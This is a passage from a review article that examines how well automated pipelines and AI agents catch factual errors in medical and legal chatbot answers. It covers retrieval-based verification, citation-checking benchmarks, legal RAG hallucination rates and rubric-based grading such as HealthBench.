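The Johns Hopkins study, by some of the same researchers, examines where the pipeline misses errors. Its main dataset is MedExpert, introduced in the first section, in which five models each answered 108 questions written by clinicians. According to DeLucia and colleagues, the models included Llama-2 Chat 7B and OpenBioLLM-70B, which are now several generations old. The clinicians highlighted factual errors in about 225 of roughly 10,000 sentences.

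MedExpert had reported low agreement between annotators, so the Johns Hopkins researchers asked five clinicians to re-examine all 225 sentences. The clinicians kept 86 as errors and cleared 139. For 63 of the cleared sentences, they simply removed the error label. Most of the other 76 involved an omission or a general comment rather than a false statement.

When the clinicians judged this double-checked subset, they could see the votes and reasoning of six AI verifiers. If the votes swayed them, they would have tended to confirm the errors the software had caught and clear the ones it had missed. The software's measured recall would then be too high.

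In the test, MedScore split the answers into claims, and a retriever found ten passages for each claim. The verifier then chose one of four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "no evidence", or "ambiguous" when the passages conflicted. The program flagged a sentence if the verifier refuted any claim in it. The researchers varied the retriever, the verifier, the source of evidence, and how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering.

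| What varied | Option | Recall on the 86 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | MedCPT, trained on medical searches | 19.8% |
| | MedCPT plus keyword search | 24.4% |
| | Those two plus two more retrievers | 18.6% |
| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general retriever | 25.6% |
| Evidence | Library of 30.3 million medical passages | 25.6% |
| | Google Scholar | 15.1% |
| | Google Search | 17.4% |
| | Google Scholar and Google Search combined | 15.1% |
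| GPT-5.4's reasoning effort | Low | 25.6% |
| | Medium | 23.3% |
| | High | 25.6% |

GPT-5.4 was the verifier in all these runs. The differences between retrievers could be due to chance. High reasoning effort used eight times as many reasoning tokens as low effort but found no more errors. Web search did worse than the fixed library, which draws on PubMed papers, textbooks and the clinical reference StatPearls. The overall difference between evidence sources was statistically significant, but no pair of sources differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

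The next table compares the six verifiers, all using the Qwen3 retriever and the medical library. The last column gives the share of claims on which Claude Opus 4.7, as a judge, found no fault in the verifier's reasoning.

| Verifier | Recall | Precision | Faultless reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 34.9% | 54.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.6% | 56.4% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 22.1% | 63.3% | 79% |
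| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 19.8% | 58.6% | 75% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 16.3% | 56.0% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 8.1% | 53.8% | 67% |

Mistral Small 3, an older and smaller model, found the most errors but reasoned worst. The Johns Hopkins researchers attribute its recall mostly to lucky guesses, but that judgment may be too harsh. Based on counts calculated from the percentages, Mistral flagged 16 more sentences than GPT-5.4 and caught eight more real errors. The extra flags were therefore right 50% of the time, while random flags would have been right 38% of the time, the share of sentences in the subset that contain errors. The subset is small, though, so Mistral's lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

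MedGemma, which Google tuned on medical text, found twice as many errors as Gemma 3, the general model with the same design. That gap isn't statistically significant either, and MedGemma still missed five of every six errors.

### Where the evidence fell short

To find out why the pipeline missed so much, the Johns Hopkins researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label 200 passages from each retriever. On a sample of 50 passages, its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels (kappa 0.86). The table gives the rate of each fault for the medical retriever and the best general one. A passage can have several faults.

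| Fault in the passage | MedCPT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the claim | 35% | 14% |
| About a related drug, condition or procedure | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Too broad or too narrow for the claim | 57.5% | 56% |
| Weak source, such as a small study or an opinion | 62% | 46.5% |
| On the topic but neither affirms nor denies the claim | 46.5% | 41% |
| Badly cut from its source | 3.5% | 4.5% |
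| No fault of any kind | 2% | 14.5% |

Even with Qwen3, the verifier could expect only one or two sound passages among the ten it received for a claim.

A retrieved passage can be on the right topic and still not help to check a claim. One claim in MedExpert said that a scan checks that the placenta is not too low in the uterus, "a condition known as placenta accreta". A low-lying placenta is actually called placenta praevia. In placenta accreta, the placenta grows too deeply into the wall of the uterus. One retrieved passage was about the importance of imaging for placenta accreta, but did not explain what the condition was. Another was about ultrasound and placenta praevia. A doctor who read both would probably notice the mix-up, but neither passage contradicts the claim outright.

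Scope problems are just as common. For a claim that a doctor may recommend temporarily reducing a dose of Prozac, the retriever found a passage about raising antidepressant doses in patients who had not responded to treatment. The passage covers a whole class of drugs and a different clinical problem.

A web search can find looser evidence than a medical library. One chatbot answer stated that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". The clinician objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when given the medical library's definition, a sustained fall in blood pressure of a certain size within three minutes of standing, but supported it when given Google results. One of those results, from UCLA Health, put the diagnosis in brackets after the words "Feeling dizzy when standing up", as a page for patients might reasonably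 do. The Johns Hopkins researchers treat this as false content on an authoritative site. It could also be ordinary shorthand that only a strict reader would reject, like several of the disputes in the previous section.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

Claude Opus 4.7 also labelled the verifiers' written reasoning on 281 claims. Here are the rates for the strongest and weakest reasoners.

| Fault in the reasoning | GPT-5.4 | Mistral Small 3 |
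|---|---|---|
| Ignored relevant passages | 3.2% | 20.6% |
| Misread a passage | 1.4% | 16.0% |
| Concluded more than the passages allowed | 6.4% | 18.1% |
| Failed to reconcile conflicting passages | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Missed an obvious clinical point | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| More certain than the evidence justified | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Less certain than the evidence justified | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| Used information from outside the passages | 0% | 2.8% |

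Concluding too much from the evidence was the most common mistake for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6. This includes treating evidence as a refutation when it doesn't contradict the claim, and applying a finding about one group of patients to everyone.

These rates are less reliable than those for passages. Human annotators and Claude gave the same label 80% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement was 0.57, and only 0.26 on whether the verifier had selected the right passages.

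Even so, GPT-5.4's results suggest that evidence was its main problem. Its reasoning was sound on 89% of claims, yet it missed three quarters of the faulty sentences. The labels measure whether a verifier handled its passages properly, and it can do that with poor passages and still miss a false claim. Weaker verifiers had problems with both evidence and reasoning.

### What should "no evidence" count as?

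The recall figures so far count a sentence as flagged only if the verifier refuted one of its claims. The Johns Hopkins study also reports results with "no evidence" and "ambiguous" counted as flags. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the double-checked subset with the best retriever. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Verdicts counted as errors | Real errors found (of 86) | False alarms (of 139) | Recall | Precision |
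|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 22 | 17 | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 36 | 41 | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 48 | 54 | 55.8% | 47.1% |

The widest rule more than doubles recall and lowers precision by nine points, but its F1 of 51% is below the 55% that flagging all 225 sentences would give. Errors are so common in this subset that flagging every sentence would have a precision of 38%, with a recall of 100%.

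Counting "no evidence" as a flag adds 38 sentences, of which 14 (37%) contain errors, about the same rate as picking sentences at random. Counting "ambiguous" adds another 25, of which 12 (48%) contain errors, which is slightly better.

The result for "no evidence" is the same in the full MedExpert dataset. Clinicians marked errors in 2.2% of all sentences in the dataset. Counting "no evidence" as a flag adds roughly 1,700 flagged sentences, and about 2.2% of those also have a marked error. In this pipeline, a "no evidence" verdict therefore gave almost no information about whether a sentence was wrong.

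A claim can get this verdict because the chatbot invented something that no source mentions, or because it gave sensible advice that nobody has written a paper about. An example of the second kind is the MedExpert claim that "closely monitoring the condition may be recommended". It is hard to imagine a study that would confirm or refute this, and the retriever returned a passage about improving monitoring protocols in general.

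The program flags a whole sentence if even one of its claims is unsupported, which makes the problem worse. Sentences in the subset contain three claims on average. With the Qwen3 retriever, about 8% of claims received a "no evidence" verdict. If those verdicts were independent, about 22% of three-claim sentences would contain at least one.

The wider rule loses much more precision on ordinary answers. Across the full dataset, flagging only "refuted" verdicts catches 17% of the marked errors, and 5.6% of the flags match a marked error. The widest rule catches 45%, but it flags almost a third of all sentences, and only about 3% of those flags match a marked error. Some of the other flags are probably right, since the re-audit by Cecil and Freedman suggests that MedExpert's labels are incomplete. A person would have to read more than 3,000 flagged sentences to find out which.

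A chatbot's score is distorted if "no evidence" verdicts have to count as either true or false. Counting them as false lowers the score for sound practical advice, as probably happened to the doctor-based answers in *MedScore*, while counting them as true rewards a chatbot for inventing claims too obscure for any source to contradict. It seems better to publish separate figures for the share of claims that the verifier supported, refuted and could not resolve.

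No rule would catch the errors in 38 of the 86 faulty sentences, because GPT-5.4 judged every claim in them to be supported. The program can also flag a faulty sentence without finding the right problem. The Johns Hopkins researchers compared GPT-5.4's reasons with the clinicians' for the 48 faulty sentences that the widest rule caught. The reasons matched in 38 cases and differed in the other ten.

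### Are these limits fundamental?

The Johns Hopkins researchers conclude that the failures are "fundamental limitations of the retrieve-then-verify paradigm" in open-ended medical settings. They reason that newer components would have helped if the old ones were to blame, but a better retriever, a larger verifier, longer reasoning, medical training and web search did not improve significantly on the baseline.

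They also compare MedExpert with existing collections of medical claims, for which annotators had already identified the relevant evidence. On one of these, SciFact-Open, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 72.5%, against 8.4% on the full MedExpert dataset. Much of that gap arises because errors are rare in MedExpert. Even with the same recall and false-alarm rate as on SciFact-Open, the pipeline's F1 on MedExpert would be only about 16%.

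The gap in recall is better evidence, because recall doesn't depend on how common errors are. GPT-5.4 found 79% of the false claims in SciFact-Open and 81% in the related SciFact collection, and the medical library contains 81% and 90% of the papers behind those collections' claims. The model found only 38% in HealthVer and 34% in CovidFact, two collections of health claims for which the library contains 42% and 14% of the sources. The collections differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the pipeline can find errors when the right evidence is available.

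The Johns Hopkins researchers give three reasons why open-ended checking may not find suitable evidence. The library may not contain it. It may be buried among millions of similar passages. Or it may not match the form of the claim, so the verifier has to combine sources. In their example, checking a claim that elderly patients need a lower dose of a drug may require one passage that links age to declining liver function and another that links declining liver function to dose. The researchers expect better retrievers to reduce the second problem, so at least part of the failure isn't inherent to open-ended checking.

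The tests also include only 86 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's recall is wide (17.5% to 35.7%), and an improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better.

A larger gap in the argument is that all the versions share one design, in which the verifier must judge each claim only from a fixed set of passages. If the passages are insufficient, the prompt requires the answer "no evidence", even when the model could identify the claim as false from its own knowledge. The GPT-5 judge in the previous section had no retrieved evidence, yet its recall was 71%. That figure overstates the judge's performance and comes from different answers, but it suggests that barring a strong model from using its own knowledge could lower recall substantially.

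The web-search test changes less of this design than it might seem to, because a wider search doesn't help much if the verifier sees only a fragment of each page. In the published example, GPT-5.4 received a title, a link and a sentence or two from each of nine results, and one extract broke off in the middle of the definition needed to check the claim.

An agent that reads whole documents could open the page, check which patients a study included, and search for another source to answer questions raised by the first. That could help with badly cut passages, mismatched scope and evidence spread over several papers. The Johns Hopkins researchers list search agents among the promising solutions but did not test any, so their experiments don't show that such agents would fail. DeepFact, described in a later section, includes a verifier of this kind.

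Reading more would not solve every problem. Some medical advice has no published evidence behind it, and reading a whole page for patients may not clarify a term that the page uses loosely. An agent would also still depend on the splitter. If the splitter dropped "if you are pregnant" from the coffee claim, the agent could refute good advice even after reading every page on caffeine.

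## What can tools check in legal answers?

A lawyer who states a rule normally cites the decision or statute behind it, so a program can look up that source and compare it with the sentence. Finding the source is harder in medicine, where a fact-checker has to search millions of passages for one relevant to a claim. But even a genuine legal source may not support the sentence or apply to the reader's case.

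### Seven checks on one sentence

In a federal lawsuit in Colorado, the plaintiff wrote that courts have an inherent power "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The plaintiff cited *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc.*, 501 U.S. 32 (1991), meaning the Supreme Court decision that starts on page 32 of volume 501 of the *United States Reports*. Liu and colleagues include this sentence among their real examples of faulty citations. Suppose the plaintiff had also pointed to page 46. A careful reader would make seven checks, roughly in order of difficulty:

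1. *Does the case exist?* Yes, a decision starts on that page of that volume.
2. *Does the name match?* Yes, the decision is *Chambers*.
3. *Is the page right?* Yes, page 46 discusses a court's power to police itself.
4. *Is the quotation exact?* No, those words appear nowhere in the decision.
5. *Does the case support the proposition?* Yes, the Court upheld sanctions against a party who had acted in bad faith.
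6. *Is it still good law?* Yes, although in 2017 the Court limited the legal fees that a judge can award under this power.
7. *Does it govern this court and these facts?* It governs federal courts, but a Colorado state court would look to its own law. Even in federal court, someone who made an honest mistake has not acted in bad faith.

Anyone with the full text and its page numbers can look up whether a cited case exists and whether its name, page and quotation are correct. Whether the case supports the proposition and whether it governs the dispute are legal judgements. Deciding whether the case is still good law takes both lookup and legal judgement. A citator, a commercial service that lists later decisions about a case, will turn up the 2017 ruling, but a lawyer has to decide whether that ruling matters here.

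The plaintiff's sentence fails an easy check but passes the harder ones, so it would mislead the judge about the wording but not about the law. A sentence is more dangerous if it passes every lookup but relies on a decision that a court has since overruled, or on a rule for a different kind of dispute.

### How well do agents find faulty citations?

Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, built a benchmark called LePhantomCite that covers checks ranging from whether a cited case exists to whether it supports the claim. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. The researchers put errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found only 42 correct. Across the benchmark,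 1,107 of 4,499 citations contain an error.

They then tested several agents, meaning programs in which a language model chooses its next step. Each agent could look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of American court decisions), open a decision, search its text or search the web. It could take up to 30 steps for each excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web. The table shows results on 390 test excerpts.

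| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |

For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent finds about 84 and raises about 120 false alarms. Claude Code finds about 63 and raises about 20. Someone using the GPT-5 agent would read roughly 100 more false alarms than with Claude Code to catch about 20 more errors. That may be worthwhile before filing a brief, but less so for a clerk screening hundreds of briefs. The comparison doesn't show which model is better, because Claude Code also had different software around the model and a simpler prompt.

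Precision would be lower on most real documents, because they contain a smaller share of faulty citations than LePhantomCite, where about a quarter are faulty. Liu and colleagues separately asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from 92 prompts. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4o (mid-2024) but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1 (late 2025). If one citation in 15 were faulty and sound citations triggered false alarms as often as in the benchmark, precision would be about 13% for the GPT-5 agent and 41% for Claude Code.

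The overall figures also hide large differences between types of error. This table gives recall for each type.

| Error | How the researchers obtained it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | Cited a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name does not match | Took the name or reference from another real case | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
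| Wrong page | Gave an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Inexact quotation | Swapped one or two words for synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Unsupported proposition | Altered the holding, or used a model's own misstatement | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores for non-existent cases overstate the agents' ability to detect them. One invented citation, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", names a series that does not exist. A program with a list of real series could reject it without searching for the case. A chatbot can just as easily invent a volume and page in a real series, which would be harder to catch.

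All the agents did badly at finding wrong page numbers, though this should be simple. Part of the reason is that official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and 19.9% of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The other four fifths had both, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation. Claude Code's score suggests that it seldom checked pages at all. Page errors account for more than a third of the gap in recall between it and the GPT-5 agent.

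Many of the GPT-5 agent's misses also had little to do with law. It missed 49 errors, calculated from the published percentages. It ran out of steps in 37% of these cases, and in another 31% it failed in some other basic way, such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. It repeated a citation lookup in 40% of excerpts. More steps and better software might fix much of this, but real briefs are far longer than the test excerpts. Half of the excerpts contain no more than two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

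The agent also found mistakes that the original lawyers had made. Liu and colleagues list 17 of them, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and a reference to volume 587 of the *United States Reports* instead of 567. They corrected the reference labels to count these as errors. For debatable cases, such as "fact checking" quoted as "factchecking", they gave credit for flagging the discrepancy but did not penalize missing it.

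This makes the labels more accurate, but the researchers reviewed only flags from the GPT-5 agent. If another model finds a typo that GPT-5 overlooked, its flag still counts as a false alarm. The corrections therefore favour GPT-5, so Claude Code's lead in precision may be slightly larger than it appears.

### Genuine cases that the database lacks

A tool can verify that a case exists only if its database contains the case. The briefs that Liu and colleagues collected cited 27,949 different sources, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of the missing references use Westlaw's or LexisNexis's own numbering, which a free database often cannot resolve.

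The test excerpts contain 132 of these citations, which the researchers left unaltered, so flagging one as false is a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Gemini seems to have treated a failed search as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 more often kept searching, and confirmed 40 of the citations through other sources, such as a court's record of the case or a later decision that cited the same reference. It left another 33 unresolved.

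A failed search for a citation is like the "no evidence" verdict in medical fact-checking, and tools should report it separately from a finding that the citation is false. A lawyer who sees "not found in CourtListener" knows to try Westlaw, but the label "fabricated" may lead them to delete a good authority or accuse an opponent of misconduct.

Liu and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the weaker models' false alarms to cases missing from the database, but their figures suggest a smaller share. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 false alarms from Gemini and nearly 400 from GPT-5, but Gemini flagged only 87 of the missing citations and GPT-5 only 33. Unless the agents flagged the same missing cases many times, gaps in the database explain less than a tenth of the false alarms.

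The benchmark also leaves out the hardest version of this problem, which is telling a genuine case from a plausible fake when the database contains neither. Its invented cases come from series that do not exist, and the cases missing from the database are genuine. Lawyers have to make that distinction, and the results don't show how well any of these agents would make it.

People without lawyers are the most exposed to these gaps. PACER, the official system for US federal court records, charges by the page, and a single query on a commercial service can cost up to $100. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. In 2025, an Ontario tribunal said that a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists.

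### Does the source support the claim?

After finding the right decision, a tool must still check whether the lawyer has described it accurately. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this by giving each model the full text of the decision. Their benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

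A language model wrote claims supported by a court decision and then distorted them. Half of the claims in the finished set contradict the decision, for example by reversing its outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. A quarter include something the decision doesn't contain, such as a precedent the court never mentioned. The rest are supported. Seven models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or not found.

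Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. Across the seven models, 4.3% of contradicted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims absent from the decision. Llama accepted nearly half of the absent claims. Invented precedents were the hardest to catch, with an average accuracy of 72%. Contradictions are probably easier to catch because some sentence in the decision conflicts with the claim, whereas rejecting an absent claim requires checking the whole decision for support.

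Gemini 3 Flash scored best, but it also helped build the benchmark, so its score may be inflated. The scores also depend on labels that come from the instructions that produced each claim, and at least one label is open to dispute. The claim described a court decision as being about leaving the scene of an accident that caused injury. The decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which prohibits that conduct. PARCEL labels the claim "not found" because the description appears nowhere in the decision, and Demir and Canbaz criticise the models for relying on outside knowledge, but a lawyer would probably accept the description.

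An automated fact-checker did much worse on mistakes that nobody had planted. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested RefChecker, which used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare claims with the retrieved legal text. The claims came from AI answers about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert labelled 838 of them.

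The expert found seven GDPR claims that contradicted the retrieved text. RefChecker flagged about 38 GDPR claims as contradictions and was right about one of them. On the civil code, it flagged about 33 claims and caught eight of the 24 that were contradicted. Its F1 for contradictions was 4.4% on the GDPR and 28.1% on the civil code, although it was fairly good at recognising supported claims (78.6% and 85.7%).

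These figures could easily change in a larger test because so few claims were contradicted, and GPT-4 is far older than most of the models in PARCEL. Precision was low partly because contradictions were rare, making up under 4% of the expert's labels compared with half of PARCEL.

### How often do legal research tools get the law wrong?

The 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues relied on people for all of these judgements. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions, set their plan in advance, and had experts grade the answers for correctness and then groundedness.

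In one answer, Westlaw's research tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot excuse a late filing. A grader could open the rules and see that no such paragraph exists, but judging the legal claim required knowing *Kontrick v. Ryan*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision which held that deadlines under a related rule were not jurisdictional.

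Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These results are dated because the products have since changed, but the study's grading method is still the most thorough in this section.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) reports newer figures for eight systems that retrieve legal text before answering. Each system combined one of two retrievers with GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral 8x7B. The systems answered 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code, and six of them also answered 142 questions that a legal expert had written separately. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim for those six.

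| Retriever and model | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Keyword search, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Keyword search, Llama | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Search by meaning, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| Search by meaning, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
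| Search by meaning, Llama | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

On the expert's questions, Llama generally remained worse than the GPT models, but GPT-5 with keyword search went from the best result on the civil code to a tie for second worst. Das and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the ranking of systems held up. The expert's set contains many more questions with a false premise, such as one asking how the GDPR makes companies file their assessments in a public registry, although it doesn't. These questions do not explain GPT-5's worse result, because it also hallucinated on about 31% of the expert's general questions about the civil code.

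GPT-5's long answers make it look worse when hallucinations are counted per answer. With keyword search, its GDPR answers contained 18 claims on average. Only 1.5% of the claims were hallucinated, but 20% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Mixtral's rate per claim was more than twice as high, but its answers were shorter, and the same share of them contained a hallucination.

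A larger problem is that no lawyer read the systems' answers for this study. Das and colleagues reused labels that a grading program had produced for their earlier benchmark. The program was built on RefChecker, which caught one of the seven contradictions in the GDPR claims. The program compared each claim with the retrieved text and with a reference answer that GPT-4 had written and a single expert had approved. Its mistakes could raise or lower the rates.

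Some of the published numbers also conflict. The researchers report a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims, and an ordinary rate, which also counts unsupported ones. The strict rate should never be higher, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code it is 16.6%, while the ordinary rate is 8.3%. The researchers may have checked claims against different texts for the two rates. Until that is clear, the figures are better for roughly comparing systems than for estimating how often a user would get incorrect legal information. They also can't show whether legal tools have improved on the rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found, because the questions, systems and graders all differ.

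### Real law that does not apply

LePhantomCite and PARCEL don't cover the last two checks. Neither tests whether a tool detects that a court has overruled the cited decision, and CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law. An error like Lexis+ AI's outdated answer about abortion law, mentioned in the first section, could therefore go undetected.

Checking whether a law applies in a particular place is also difficult to automate. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) put 100 everyday legal problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, setting each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers looked up every law the models cited and compared it with the model's summary. When both lawyers judged the same answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66.

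Some mistakes were small. For a tenant in Los Angeles, one model gave the correct 21-day deadline for a landlord to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. For a defendant in Sydney who planned to flee, a model cited a real provision as allowing the court to issue an arrest warrant, but the provision concerns offenders who challenge a decision to revoke their parole. The rate of such errors varied significantly by city. Answers that a model repeated word for word across ten attempts were less likely to be wrong, so a tool could use inconsistency to help select which citations to send to a lawyer.

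In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue that graders should focus on these questions. They say a claim has *warrant* if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current, and has the legal force the answer gives it. For example, a dissenting opinion cannot warrant a statement of what the law is.

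In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and current, and it sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. On day 40, a user who believed the chatbot might give up an appeal they could still file. A tool would pass the answer if it checked only that the citation was real and relevant, or that the cited paragraph sets a 30-day limit.

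The example is a good argument against relying on citation checks but a weaker one against grading by lawyers. A lawyer using the 2024 method would mark the answer incorrect, because this user has 60 days. In cases like this, warrant mainly adds a record of why the answer failed.

Grading a chatbot's choice of how to respond adds more when the user leaves out an important fact. Suppose a deadline depends on who the opponent was, but the user doesn't say. "Thirty days" is then neither simply right nor simply wrong, and the best reply gives both deadlines or asks about the opponent. Taranukhin and Shwartz would grade that choice separately, by recording whether the chatbot should have answered, narrowed its claim, asked a question, given a warning, corrected a false premise or declined. A chatbot that refuses every legal question would also lose marks, because it withholds help that it could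 safely give. A label of correct or incorrect cannot record these differences well.

Their scheme also handles PARCEL's traffic case better. Besides direct support, it allows "inferential support", where the source supports a claim through a definition or cross-reference. The lawyer's description of section 600(2)(a) would probably count as inferential support.

There is little evidence yet that warrant grading would change the results of a real evaluation. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 18 short answers to six questions, all of which they wrote themselves to expose the differences. This test shows that the labels can distinguish such answers, but not how often real chatbots fail in these ways. They accept this, and say their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely led to different conclusions from existing scores.

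Lawyers may also disagree about the labels. They can easily confirm that Rule 4 exists, but may differ over whether an old decision applies to new facts. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose an "unsettled" label for questions on which legal authorities conflict, and want agreement between lawyers reported separately for each kind of judgement. That would help readers see which parts of a score depend on contested law.

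The expert time required is another obstacle. The proposed first benchmark has 250 questions and 1,500 to 3,000 claim-source pairs, and would need an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time. That leaves about five minutes per pair to read the source, confirm that it is current, and decide whether it applies. Five minutes may be enough to check a filing deadline, but it seems too short to check a claim that depends on a line of conflicting decisions.

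## Can a model apply an expert's rubric as well as another expert?

Expert time is scarce in medicine and law, so many benchmarks have experts write a rubric for each question once, then use a language model to apply it to every new answer. In medicine, these models now agree with physicians about which criteria an answer meets roughly as often as physicians agree with each other. But two graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. Also, if an answer contains a false statement that no criterion covers, the statement usually doesn't lower the answer's score.

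### From criteria to a score

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for a chatbot to answer. OpenAI produced them with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make a model fail. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

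Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia. The patient has a large joint bleed, and their blood pressure is still falling after treatment with clotting factor. The chatbot recommends fluids and more clotting factor, but doesn't tell the clinician to call for help.

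| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with specific dosing | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is the total divided by the highest possible total, which counts only the positive criteria. Here it is −3/25, or −12%. If the answer had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have gained ten points and avoided the penalty, for a score of 17/25, or 68%. Omitting that one sentence lowers the score by 80 percentage points, which seems reasonable for a patient in this condition.

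Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero. According to a later Japanese study, the original HealthBench rule applies that limit only to a model's average over all conversations. Under that rule, a dangerous answer lowers the average more than a useless one does.

The grader is also a language model, originally GPT-4.1. It receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and replies "met" or "not met". A negative criterion describes a fault, so a good answer should get "not met". The grading prompt includes worked examples of this because the reversal is easy to get wrong.

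### How closely do models match physicians?

The Decoder reports that OpenAI found GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with doctors' verdicts about as much as different doctors' verdicts agreed with each other. Two later studies by other groups make the same comparison with newer graders and publish more detail.

In the Japanese study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), physicians adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians then judged whether one chatbot answer per conversation met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. This produced 997 reference labels.

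The table compares five of the nine grader configurations against those labels. Balanced F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Because the two verdicts are about equally common here, it is close to plain accuracy. The last two columns concern whole-answer scores, in percentage points.

| Grader | Balanced F1 | Average size of error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 14.4 | −4.6 |
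| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 18.7 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | 18.4 | −14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 22.6 | −19.2 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 26.1 | −21.9 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 23.5 | |

All nine configurations gave answers lower scores than those based on the reference labels. GPT-6.1-Sol's scores were almost 22 points too low on average, enough to make a good chatbot look mediocre. The best grader was a fairly small open model, and letting it reason before answering made it slightly worse.

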